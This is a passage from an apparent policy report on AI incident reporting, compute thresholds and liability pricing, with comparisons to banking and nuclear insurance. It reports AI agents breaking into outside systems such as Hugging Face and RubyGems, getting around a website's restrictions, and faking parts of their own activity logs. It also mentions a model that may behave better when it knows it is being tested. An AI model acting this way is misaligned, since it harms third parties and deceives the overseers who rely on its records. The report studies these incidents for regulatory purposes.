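Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Three of the four parts of the law's definition of a reportable incident clearly did not apply, because each requires an injury, a death or harm from a catastrophic risk (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). OpenAI may well have lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt, and there is no sign of damage near the law's $1 billion threshold.

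The remaining part covers a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). This part is harder to dismiss, because METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, investigated the incident and found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. The law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. KQED and Mission Local both describe the exclusion more broadly, as covering events during evaluations.

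The deception must also show materially increased catastrophic risk, and officials could reasonably disagree about whether it did. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, so the state may have reached its view without knowing about the faked logs.

The Australian breach fits SB 53 even less well. Nobody was hurt, and the agent got around the Australian website's restrictions, not OpenAI's monitoring.

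The federal FRONTIER Act would cover a loss of control even if nobody was hurt, so it would very probably have required a report on the Hugging Face incident. The Australian case is less certain because the bill doesn't define loss of control. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", which most people would call a loss of control, but it could have argued that it still controlled any agent it could switch off.

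In the EU, the AI Act and the Code of Practice support different conclusions about whether the incidents had to be reported. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm that results, so a company could argue that none of the four OpenAI incidents did enough harm to qualify. Even if RubyGems counted as critical infrastructure, the Act covers only irreversible disruption, and the site was accepting new accounts again after four days.

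But the Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, and doesn't say that the breach must first have injured someone or damaged property. A regulator could therefore argue that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable even without injury or damage, and the company could reply that a voluntary code cannot widen a legal definition. The company's position would be weaker if the agents had taken personal data, because the Act also covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The AI Office's decision will greatly affect data collection, since most of the year's incidents were break-ins without obvious injury or damage.

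### What California has received

There is no public sign that any developer filed a report under SB 53 about these incidents. A report could exist without the public knowing, because developers file through a confidential portal, described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities about Hugging Face, but that does not show that it filed a formal report anywhere.

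Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state does not appear to have published a count of reports. Its first annual summary is due on 1 January 2027, according to the text of the law on the legal site Counsel Stack. The summary will cover only critical safety incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The governor's office referred to dozens of incidents during the year, but the summary could show none if officials apply the reasoning they used for Hugging Face to the rest.

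That would be an odd result for a law whose findings describe timely reporting as essential for informing authorities about emerging risks (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53* (2025)). A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services defended the threshold, telling Mission Local that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company. That position is reasonable for an emergency agency, which does not want to sort through hundreds of minor reports. But the summary would badly mislead anyone who used it to estimate how often AI agents break into other people's systems.

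### Late discovery and late notification

A reporting deadline starts only when the developer discovers the incident. In the Australian case, OpenAI took 54 days to discover the breach and another 30 to tell the agency. California is now considering a 48-hour deadline, which would have cut the total delay from 84 days to 56.

The RubyGems attack may be an even clearer example. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, suggests two possible explanations for OpenAI's silence: either the company still could not find the attack in its logs after the Hugging Face and wiki cases, or it knew and decided not to tell RubyGems. A large penalty might change such a decision, but it would not make a company report an attack it had failed to notice.

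To catch unnoticed incidents, a law would have to make developers look for them. The EU Code partly does this. Companies that sign it must monitor the press, research papers and incident databases, and give outsiders a clear way to report problems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). Even a fairly simple check might have caught the RubyGems incident, since the RubyGems team had announced the attack publicly and hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names or listed authors.

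Outside investigation could also help, but OpenAI restricted it after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI limited METR and Redwood to examining events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded, according to Mission Local. An actuary would need that information to judge whether other developers were likely to have the same kind of incident.

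Even if SB 53 had applied, it would not have required OpenAI to warn RubyGems, because the reports it requires go to public authorities. The agents had tried to exploit a security flaw that RubyGems discovered only in July. If OpenAI had recognised the attack in May and warned RubyGems, RubyGems could have fixed the flaw about two months earlier.

### California's response

On 18 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked how to extend mandatory reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including break-ins like those of the summer, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

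The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends that developers report more kinds of safety incident and that the deadline for critical ones fall from 15 days to 48 hours. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several other proposals that could produce better information:

- whistleblower protection for contractors and former employees
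- mandatory testing by independent evaluators, with the state licensing them and possibly assigning them to companies
- disclosure of how much computing power developers use to automate AI research

The evaluators would give regulators their unredacted findings. The state could also order a developer to shut down a dangerous model, and the Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after each order (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*).

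The independent evaluators might improve the data more than the shorter deadline would. With continuous access to a developer's systems, they could find incidents that the developer had missed or preferred not to report. Whether they would depends partly on who hires them. A METR staff member told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, so the proposal to have the state assign them matters. None of the recommendations CalMatters lists would make companies report the cost of an incident.

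The recommendations are not yet law. The legislature returns on 7 December. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting". OpenAI, which opposed a stricter California bill in 2024, now wants the state to strengthen SB 53.

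That earlier bill, SB 1047, would have combined safety audits with clearer liability for developers. Newsom vetoed it and signed SB 53 a year later, so California in effect chose reporting without new liability rules. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. In November, Attorney General Rob Bonta turned to ordinary litigation and sued OpenAI over its agents' cyberattacks. If the case gets far enough that both sides must hand over documents, it may reveal more about causes and costs than any report filed under SB 53.

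### What a regulator could have estimated

In 2024, eight of California's representatives in Congress described the concerns behind SB 1047 as "hypothetical". At the start of 2026, a regulator trying to price AI risk would still have had almost no record of agents breaking into other organisations' systems, and a charge based only on past losses would have included nothing for this kind of failure. By the end of the year, the regulator would have known that such break-ins had happened at several developers and that months can pass before anyone identifies the source.

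The regulator still could not have calculated an incident rate. These incidents occurred during training and testing, so the right calculation would be to divide the number of incidents by something like the number of hours that agents run inside the company, rather than by the number of customers using a model. Only the developer knows how many hours its agents run.

The number of separate events the regulator should count is also unclear. The agents that attacked RubyGems opened 49 of the same files as the agents that took over the German wiki, which suggests they were doing similar work. If OpenAI's four incidents were independent, the usual 95 per cent interval for its annual rate would run from about 1.1 to 10.2. If all four came from one flaw in how the company trained or tested its agents, the count is one, and the interval for new flaws would run from about 0.03 to 5.6 a year. Both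 ranges assume there were no other incidents, which is unlikely.

Wider reporting would allow a better estimate of how many incidents remain hidden. Suppose developers report 20 break-ins in a year, and victims and researchers independently report 15, five of which the developers also reported. Developers have then reported a third of the break-ins that outsiders found. If they reported the same share of all break-ins, there were about 60 in total, and the two lists together contain only 30 of them.

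Biologists use this method to count fish. It undercounts incidents if conspicuous ones are more likely to appear on both lists, as they probably are. California already accepts reports from both developers and the public, so it could try this method once the law covers enough incidents to fill both lists.

The cost of these incidents would have been much harder to estimate. The reported harms are mostly interrupted services, exposed files and staff time, and nobody has published a total. If there were 36 break-ins during the year and each cost its victim $2 million, the total would be $72 million. A 0.03 per cent annual chance of a $500 billion disaster would add $150 million to the expected loss, more than twice the total for the break-ins. The incidents provide very little evidence about that chance. Even if none of the 36 became a catastrophe, the 95 per cent upper bound on the share of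 break-ins that do would be about 8 per cent, and higher if several of the 36 had the same cause.

The frequency of break-ins may also change quickly. OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules because of the Hugging Face incident, according to The Next Web, and other developers have had the same warning. A charge based on the number of break-ins in 2026 would be too high for 2027 if the new precautions work, but it could be far too low if more capable agents find ways around them.

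## What does compute reporting tell a regulator?

With compute reporting, a regulator can learn how much computation went into a model before anyone has used it. Incident reports come only after the event, and in 2026 some disclosures took months. But a liability charge has to reflect the harm a model might do, and the amount of computation used to make the model has become a considerably weaker indicator of that harm since governments first wrote compute into their rules.

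### How to estimate training compute

The usual formula is *C* ≈ 6*ND*. *C* is the training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and *D* is the number of tokens (the words and word fragments it learns from). For each token, a computer performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. A model with 10<sup>12</sup> parameters and 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens therefore takes about

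6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP,

which is just above the line in the American state laws.

*N* includes only active parameters, because many large models use just part of the network for each token. A model that uses a tenth of its ten trillion parameters at a time needs about as much computation per token as a model that uses all of its one trillion.

The other method calculates the total from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the training time. If 40,000 chips can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed for 87 days, the total is again 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The share, called utilisation, is the hardest part for an outsider to know, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 30 per cent the same run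 comes to 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>, and at 50 per cent to 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>, so an outsider could not tell which side of the legal line it was on.

The two methods agree closely for OpenAI's GPT-4, if leaked figures are right. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found that OpenAI used around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. If the chips ran at about a third of their top speed, that is roughly 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. SemiAnalysis also reported that the model had about 280 billion active parameters and was trained on 13 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 2.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

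A regulator could check a developer in the same way, since chip purchases, cloud invoices and electricity bills leave records with other companies. Suppose a developer used the formula to declare 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations but had kept its 40,000 chips busy on the project for 174 days instead of 87. The declaration would account for only half of the computation. The rest might have an innocent explanation, such as failed runs, or the developer might have left out part of the training.

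Reinforcement learning would be the easiest part of training to leave out of a compute report. In this later stage, a model practises on tasks and learns from the attempts that succeed. Generating the attempts takes about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters, so a trillion-parameter model that generated 10<sup>13</sup> tokens would use 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, not counting the compute needed to learn from them.

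### Thresholds and amounts

American compute reporting began with President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023. It initially applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly genetic sequences (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*). The second threshold was lower because of fears that even a fairly small biological model might help someone design a pathogen. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities, who held the model weights and what their safety tests had found.

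The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, enough to finish a 10<sup>26</sup>-operation training run in about a month at 40 per cent utilisation. The government would then have had both the model and the hardware information needed for the check described above.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed collecting this information through a quarterly survey. A company would have had to notify the department if it had trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, planned to do so within six months, or acquired a large enough computing cluster. It would then have had to answer the department's questions. President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, before the department had finalized the survey.

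The EU still requires a company to notify the European Commission within two weeks once a general-purpose model passes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or once the company knows that it will. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission asks companies to estimate a model's training compute before the main training run begins. It accepts either method of estimation, with a margin of error of up to 30 per cent. Companies must also record training compute in technical documentation that the AI Office can demand. This duty also applies to models well below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though most open-source models below that threshold are exempt.

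California's SB 53 uses a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> to decide which developers it covers, but those developers do not have to report how much compute they used. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* does not include training compute in its list of what a developer must publish about a new model, which covers items such as the release date, languages, intended uses and, for large developers, assessments of catastrophic risk.

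Under California's threshold, the state learns only whether a developer has exceeded it. The state cannot distinguish a developer that trained a model with 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations from one that used 5 × 10<sup>27</sup>, and a developer that has never gone above 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> does not have to report anything. Of the two frontier laws in force in December 2026, only the EU's requires developers to report amounts, so only the EU could use them to help set a charge.

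The two laws also define training compute differently. The EU includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, while California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not synthetic data. If a developer used 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP for the main run, 10<sup>25</sup> for reinforcement learning and 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> for synthetic data, it would report 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> to the EU but could argue that its total in California was only 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Anyone combining reports from several governments would need to know which definition each used.

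California may soon ask for amounts of compute as well. The November recommendations would make companies disclose how much compute they use to automate AI research. Wiblin notes that they would also let the state cap that amount. Officials would need regular company-wide figures to enforce such a cap.

### Finding developers that could cause great harm

At its most modest, a liability regime would use compute only to decide which companies need to pay a charge or hold capital at all. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defended compute as an initial filter of this kind because it had tracked capability fairly well, developers could estimate it before training began, and outsiders could verify it. They thought no other measure was as suitable for this purpose. But they did not want regulators to choose safety measures from the compute figure alone, and a model above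 the threshold would be examined more closely.

In the same year Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, called fixed thresholds shortsighted in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was uncertain and changing quickly. In one of her examples, Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a much larger model released a year earlier, in 2023. By the 6*ND* formula, Llama used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures.

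Hooker has turned out to be right about the speed of change. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. The estimates range from just under threefold to fourfold a year, so the same performance takes a tenth of the compute after 20 to 27 months. If the threefold rate has held since Biden signed his order, a capability that took 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP then would take about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> in December 2026, which is below even the EU's threshold.

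Developers also stopped using more pretraining compute for every new model. (Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.) Transformer cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that GPT-5, released in 2025, took less pretraining compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. If OpenAI had kept to its earlier pattern of growth, GPT-5 would have needed about 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. It used less partly because chips were scarce and partly because researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance. Epoch's researchers expected the growth to resume with GPT-6.

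The strongest evidence against the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold came on 4 December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year took less compute than that to train, including some that had set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models were far below the threshold and that outsiders tend to overestimate the training compute (the Chinese technology site 机器之心, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026).

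Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer in California, because one model above the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is enough and "most" suggests that at least one crossed it. But California's definition of a reportable incident refers to frontier models, so if a model trained with 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations got out of control and injured people, its developer could argue that it had nothing to report. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks that a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any training run above 10<sup>26</sup>. The law would never cover a new company that managed this.

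Anthropic has been asking legislators since June to lower the compute threshold for large developers to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. The investor David Sacks objected in October that a draft federal bill with that threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He is right that it could reach beyond the largest companies. A run of that size takes about 3,200 chips of the kind that was standard in 2025, working for 90 days. At $2 per chip per hour, it would cost around $14 million, which many start-ups can afford. His objection is weaker against duties that also depend on revenue, such as some of California's, which apply only to companies with revenue above $500 million.

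A threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> would also go out of date, because lowering the threshold tenfold offsets only about two years of algorithmic progress. Bommasani and colleagues recommended that legislators provide for replacing the metric as well as updating the number.

A capable model may have a low compute figure for reasons other than better algorithms. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines several techniques that preserve or raise capability while using less training compute. For example, a developer can fine-tune or build on an existing model, or let a smaller one use more computation on each answer. A developer can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation. If the stronger model belongs to another developer, the new model benefits from compute that appears only in that developer's report.

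ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese labs are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. That advantage comes from sources such as distillation, published research and stolen secrets, and it would not show up in a Chinese lab's training compute.

Outsiders can check a company's total compute much more easily than the compute used to train any one model, but the laws are about individual models. According to Transformer, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a 10<sup>27</sup> run would take at least 200,000 of them. No company could conceal a fleet of that size. But a 10<sup>26</sup> run would have occupied only about 32,000 chips for 90 days, or 6 per cent of the fleet, and a 10<sup>25</sup> run well under 1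 per cent. An inspector could confirm how many chips the company had and still not know what it was training on them.

A training compute threshold now misses some of the models it should catch. It can still help if a regulator sets it low and reviews it often. Its failures would matter more under liability rules than under reporting rules, because a company that stayed below the threshold would avoid paying a charge as well as doing some paperwork.

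### Measuring exposure

Training compute can't serve as an exposure base, because an exposure base has to rise with the number of chances for harm. A model's training compute stays the same however many people use the model. Suppose two developers each train a model with 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and each model causes one $10,000 loss per million requests. If the first model handles ten million requests a year and the second ten billion, their expected annual losses are $100,000 and $100 million, even though the developers would report the same compute.

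Inference compute, the computation a model uses when it runs, is a better candidate. It grows quickly, at about 2*N* operations per token. If customers of the trillion-parameter model processed ten trillion tokens a day, the model would use as much compute in six days as its training did. But inference compute also rises with model size. A customer who switched to a model with twice as many active parameters would double the figure without making any more requests, so a regulator interested in ordinary use would do better to count requests or tokens.

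In 2024, Kolt and colleagues proposed that developers give the government statistics on how people use their models, along with the compute and other details of current and upcoming training runs. Other developers and independent experts would see only the information about risks and safeguards, because the rest is commercially sensitive. With both sets of figures, a regulator could use compute to identify the companies and usage to calculate their loss rates.

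A regulator could use the compute a company uses internally as a proxy for the hours its agents run when comparing rates of break-ins during training and testing. If one developer's agents used 10<sup>27</sup> operations in a year and broke into four outside systems, and another's used 10<sup>26</sup> and broke into one, the first would have four times as many incidents but fewer than half as many per operation. A regulator with only the incident reports would wrongly rank the first developer as worse.

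Counting what the agents do would be more precise, and at least one developer already does it. Anthropic measured more than 30,000 research and engineering agents running at once on its internal platform, according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). Its monitoring systems examined more than a billion of the agents' decisions and blocked more than 21,000, or about one in 47,000. Some of the blocked decisions were presumably near misses, and the total examined shows how many opportunities there were for one. As with banned accounts, though, a stricter monitor would raise the number blocked even if the agents behaved no worse.

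### Standing in for severity

The case for scaling a charge to training compute is that more compute generally produces a more capable model, which could do more damage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is an even less direct one. It accepts compute as a way to decide which models to examine, but advises against basing high-stakes decisions directly on it.

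Even if severity rises with compute, a regulator would need to know how fast. If the worst harm a model could do were proportional to its training compute, a model trained with 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP should pay ten times as much as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>. If the harm rose with the 0.3 power of compute, it should pay about twice as much. Nobody has the data to choose between these exponents. Only a record of losses from models of different sizes could settle the question, and with one, the regulator would have much less need to use compute as a proxy for harm.

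Compute figures also don't measure safeguards. A model's training compute is the same whether its developer guards the weights closely or lets a thief copy them, so a charge based only on compute would not reward security. A developer could lower its bill by training with less compute, perhaps by relying more on distillation or reinforcement learning, and the resulting model might be just as dangerous.

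A small set of figures from Anthropic suggests that larger models may behave better. The company gave four models an automated test for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions contrary to what a model's developers intend. 机器之心 reports scores, from the smallest model to the largest, of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. Even if larger models misbehave less often, they could do more damage when they do, so expected harm might rise or fall as compute increases.

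A report that broke down a company's compute by purpose could give a regulator a little evidence of how much care the company takes. According to Infobae, Anthropic calculated that 6 per cent of its research and development compute went to safety work in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026. A regulator should be wary of rewarding a high percentage, since some research improves both safety and capability, and a company could easily relabel it as safety work. The percentage also would not show whether the safety work had succeeded.

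### Adjusting compute or counting money instead

Effective compute, an alternative that Heim and Koessler discuss, adjusts the raw figure for better algorithms. If algorithms had become nine times as efficient since a reference date, a model trained with 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would have an effective compute of 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup>. This would correct for the drift in principle, but effective compute is hard to calculate in practice because each developer has its own algorithms, keeps them secret, and may have improved much more at some tasks than at others. A regulator could apply one multiplier to the whole industry, but this would understate the effective compute of the companies with the best algorithms, the ones it most wants to catch. Cutting the threshold by two-thirds every year would have much the same effect as a single multiplier and be far simpler to administer.

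Revenue and spending are easier to audit than any kind of compute, and they indicate roughly how widely customers use a company's models. But a revenue test exempts small companies, which are the most likely to be judgment-proof. A well-funded start-up with no sales would escape a charge that began at $500 million of revenue, just as it escapes California's penalty for not reporting. A spending test could cover it. The FRONTIER Act's rule on private assessors applies only to companies that meet both tests, so it would exempt this start-up too.

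*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating companies instead of models. It suggests using a company's total spending on AI research and development to decide which companies the rules cover. This suits liability, because the company is the one that pays damages. Regulating the company also covers its experiments and internal use of models. A small company that produced a dangerous model cheaply would still escape, so a regulator would need some way to add individual companies to the list. The EU has a similar mechanism for models, under which the Commission can designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP on other grounds, including its capabilities and whether it has at least 10,000 business users in the EU.

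Compute could be useful in such a rule if companies reported a yearly total. Kaplan criticizes the figure for a single training run, but he still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use a lot of it. A yearly total would include all three. It would also be easier to check against a company's chips, and nobody would have to decide where one training run ends and the next begins.

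### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as a shared measure on which developers could base common limits. They would promise not to cross each limit until they had reached a specified milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

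Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in text it has not seen before. Researchers usually quote its logarithm, also called pretraining loss. OpenAI's figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major mathematical results in 2026. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5's uncertainty was on average equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the later model's was equivalent to choosing among 2.1.

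As a filter, perplexity has an important advantage over compute because it improves when algorithms do. A developer that halved its training compute through better methods would report less compute but the same perplexity. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that a METR employee, speaking personally, called perplexity much better than compute alone for this reason. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a perplexity between 0.68 and 0.70, although he says he does not know what they will be. He did not propose a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

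A regulator cannot compare the scores between companies. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which no competitor can see. Anthropic's published loss for Fable 5.2 is 0.237 and OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, but the companies used different data, so the gap does not show which model is stronger. A government could fix this by testing every model on the same secret text and adjusting for differences in how models divide text into tokens.

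*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's figures, but raised three objections to using loss as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The table shows the loss of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
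|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to about 140. Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside pretraining. The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. Radar Digital reports that METR estimated OpenAI's loss has been falling four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did between 2022 and 2025, but measured capability did not speed up to match.

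Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make their loss look worse. According to 机器之心, he gives the example of changing how quickly the learning rate falls at the end of training, which could raise the loss without weakening the finished model. Developers would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers do not pay for low loss. They would have an even stronger incentive if a government based a liability charge on the loss. In contrast, a developer that wanted to look weaker on a broad capability test would have to sell a worse product or deceive the testers.

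The third objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this could be more dangerous, because a badly designed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores by any means. OpenAI worries instead that models with stronger pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down, which makes them harder to monitor. Both effects may be real, and there is not yet enough evidence to say which is larger.

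*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) gives a further, mathematical reason not to treat perplexity as a measure of competence. It shows that the model with the lower perplexity is not always the more accurate one. Suppose two models answer the same yes-or-no questions. The first always gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, so it gets every question right, and its average loss is −ln 0.6, or about 0.51. The second gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on nine questions out of ten and 0.4 on the tenth, so it gets a tenth of the questions wrong, but its average loss is only about 0.10. The second model has the lower perplexity, despite being less accurate, because it is much more confident when it is right.

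Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the model's capability after all training is complete, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the company's research is done by AI. His figures favor Claude, since Anthropic tested it in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public ones. But the argument about o3 and GPT-4.5 does not depend on Claude's scores.

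These measures would take much more work to collect than a compute figure, and someone outside the company would have to check them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to 机器之心. That access matters because the strongest models are often unreleased. In November, Anthropic had an internal model that scored 186.3 on its capability index, while Fable 5.2, the best model it had released, scored 179.4.

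## What do other industries show about the order?

Regulators and insurers in other industries have also had to price harms they had rarely or never seen. Banking is the clearest case of regulators collecting loss data before setting a charge. In nuclear power, cybersecurity, driverless cars, aviation and anaesthesia, insurance or liability came first, and good data came years or decades later.

### Banks counted their losses first

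Operational risk is the risk that a bank will lose money through fraud, mistakes, lawsuits or computer failures. Most such losses are small, but a few can ruin a bank. In 1995, one trader's hidden losses of more than £800 million destroyed the British bank Barings.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets minimum capital standards for the world's main banking systems, decided around 2000 that banks should hold capital against these losses. It knew very little about their size, so it asked the banks. An early survey collected about 27,000 losses from 30 banks. A second survey, in 2002, covered losses from 2001 of at least €10,000 each. It collected more than 47,000 from 89 banks, totalling almost €7.8 billion. The Committee published its new rules, known as Basel II, in June 2004.

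In 2002 a dozen banks also founded ORX, an association whose members share anonymised records of their losses so that each can learn from events that have happened only to others.

The 47,000 records were far more than the 1,082 that actuaries ask for when estimating how often ordinary losses occur. But banks that used Basel II's most advanced option had a much harder estimate to make. They had to build their own models and hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in 1,000. They needed only five years of their own loss records to do this, or three when they started.

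The Committee did not set the simpler charges from loss records either. A bank using the most basic option held capital equal to 15 per cent of its gross income. The Committee chose percentages like this one so that operational risk would account for about 12 per cent of the minimum capital regulators then required. It had earlier proposed a target of 20 per cent.

By 2008 the Committee had far more data. That year's exercise covered 121 banks in 17 countries and more than ten million losses, worth about €60 billion. Yet both kinds of charge worked badly. In 2014 the Committee reported that the simple charges had stayed level or fallen after the financial crisis because banks' income had dropped, even though their operational losses had grown. In 2016 it proposed abolishing the banks' own models, saying that they were too complex and that banks modelled the risk too differently for anyone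 to compare the results or have much confidence in them.

In December 2017 the Committee replaced every option with one formula. It starts with a basic charge, *B*, that depends on the size of the bank's business. Regulators then multiply *B* by

ln(*e* − 1 + (15*L*/*B*)<sup>0.8</sup>),

where *L* is the bank's average annual operational loss over ten years. Suppose *B* is €1.47 billion. If the bank loses €98 million a year, 15*L* equals *B*, the multiplier is 1 and the charge stays at €1.47 billion. If the bank's losses double, the charge rises by only 24 per cent. A bank with no losses at all would still have to hold 54 per cent of *B*.

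The Committee also let national regulators fix the multiplier at 1, which removes a bank's losses from the calculation. The European Union and Britain both did so after more than 15 years of collecting loss data, so their charge is based only on the size of the business.

The same reforms set a minimum for the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models for other risks. Kress (2026), in *Courting Crisis*, explains that this minimum was meant to stop banks from exploiting those models to hold less capital. Kress also describes a Basel rule that requires a bank to hold more capital when it lacks reliable prices for something it trades. American regulators proposed the reverse in March 2026, and Kress objects that this would encourage banks to move their risks to wherever the data are poorest. A rule like Basel's would give an AI developer a reason to produce data, because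 leaving a regulator uninformed would cost it money.

Banking's experience suggests that a few years of reports may not be enough to set the size of a charge for rare disasters. The Basel Committee has no legal power over banks, but its members include the national regulators who do. These regulators could draw on records from thousands of banks, and accountants already measured the harm in money. AI regulators have none of these advantages to the same degree.

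### Nuclear insurers set a price before any accident

American insurers began to cover nuclear reactors before any loss history existed. No company would risk enough money alone, so in 1956 hundreds of them formed three pools. Together the pools could offer $60 million of liability cover for each reactor and another $60 million for damage to the plant. Foreign reinsurers later supplied about a third of the money, according to *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance*, an account of the first eleven years by the actuary McClure.

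Early studies suggested that an accident could theoretically cost a billion dollars or more, and power companies would not build reactors if they might have to pay that much. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Act required owners of large reactors to buy all the private liability cover available, promised another $500 million from the government, and capped total liability at $560 million.

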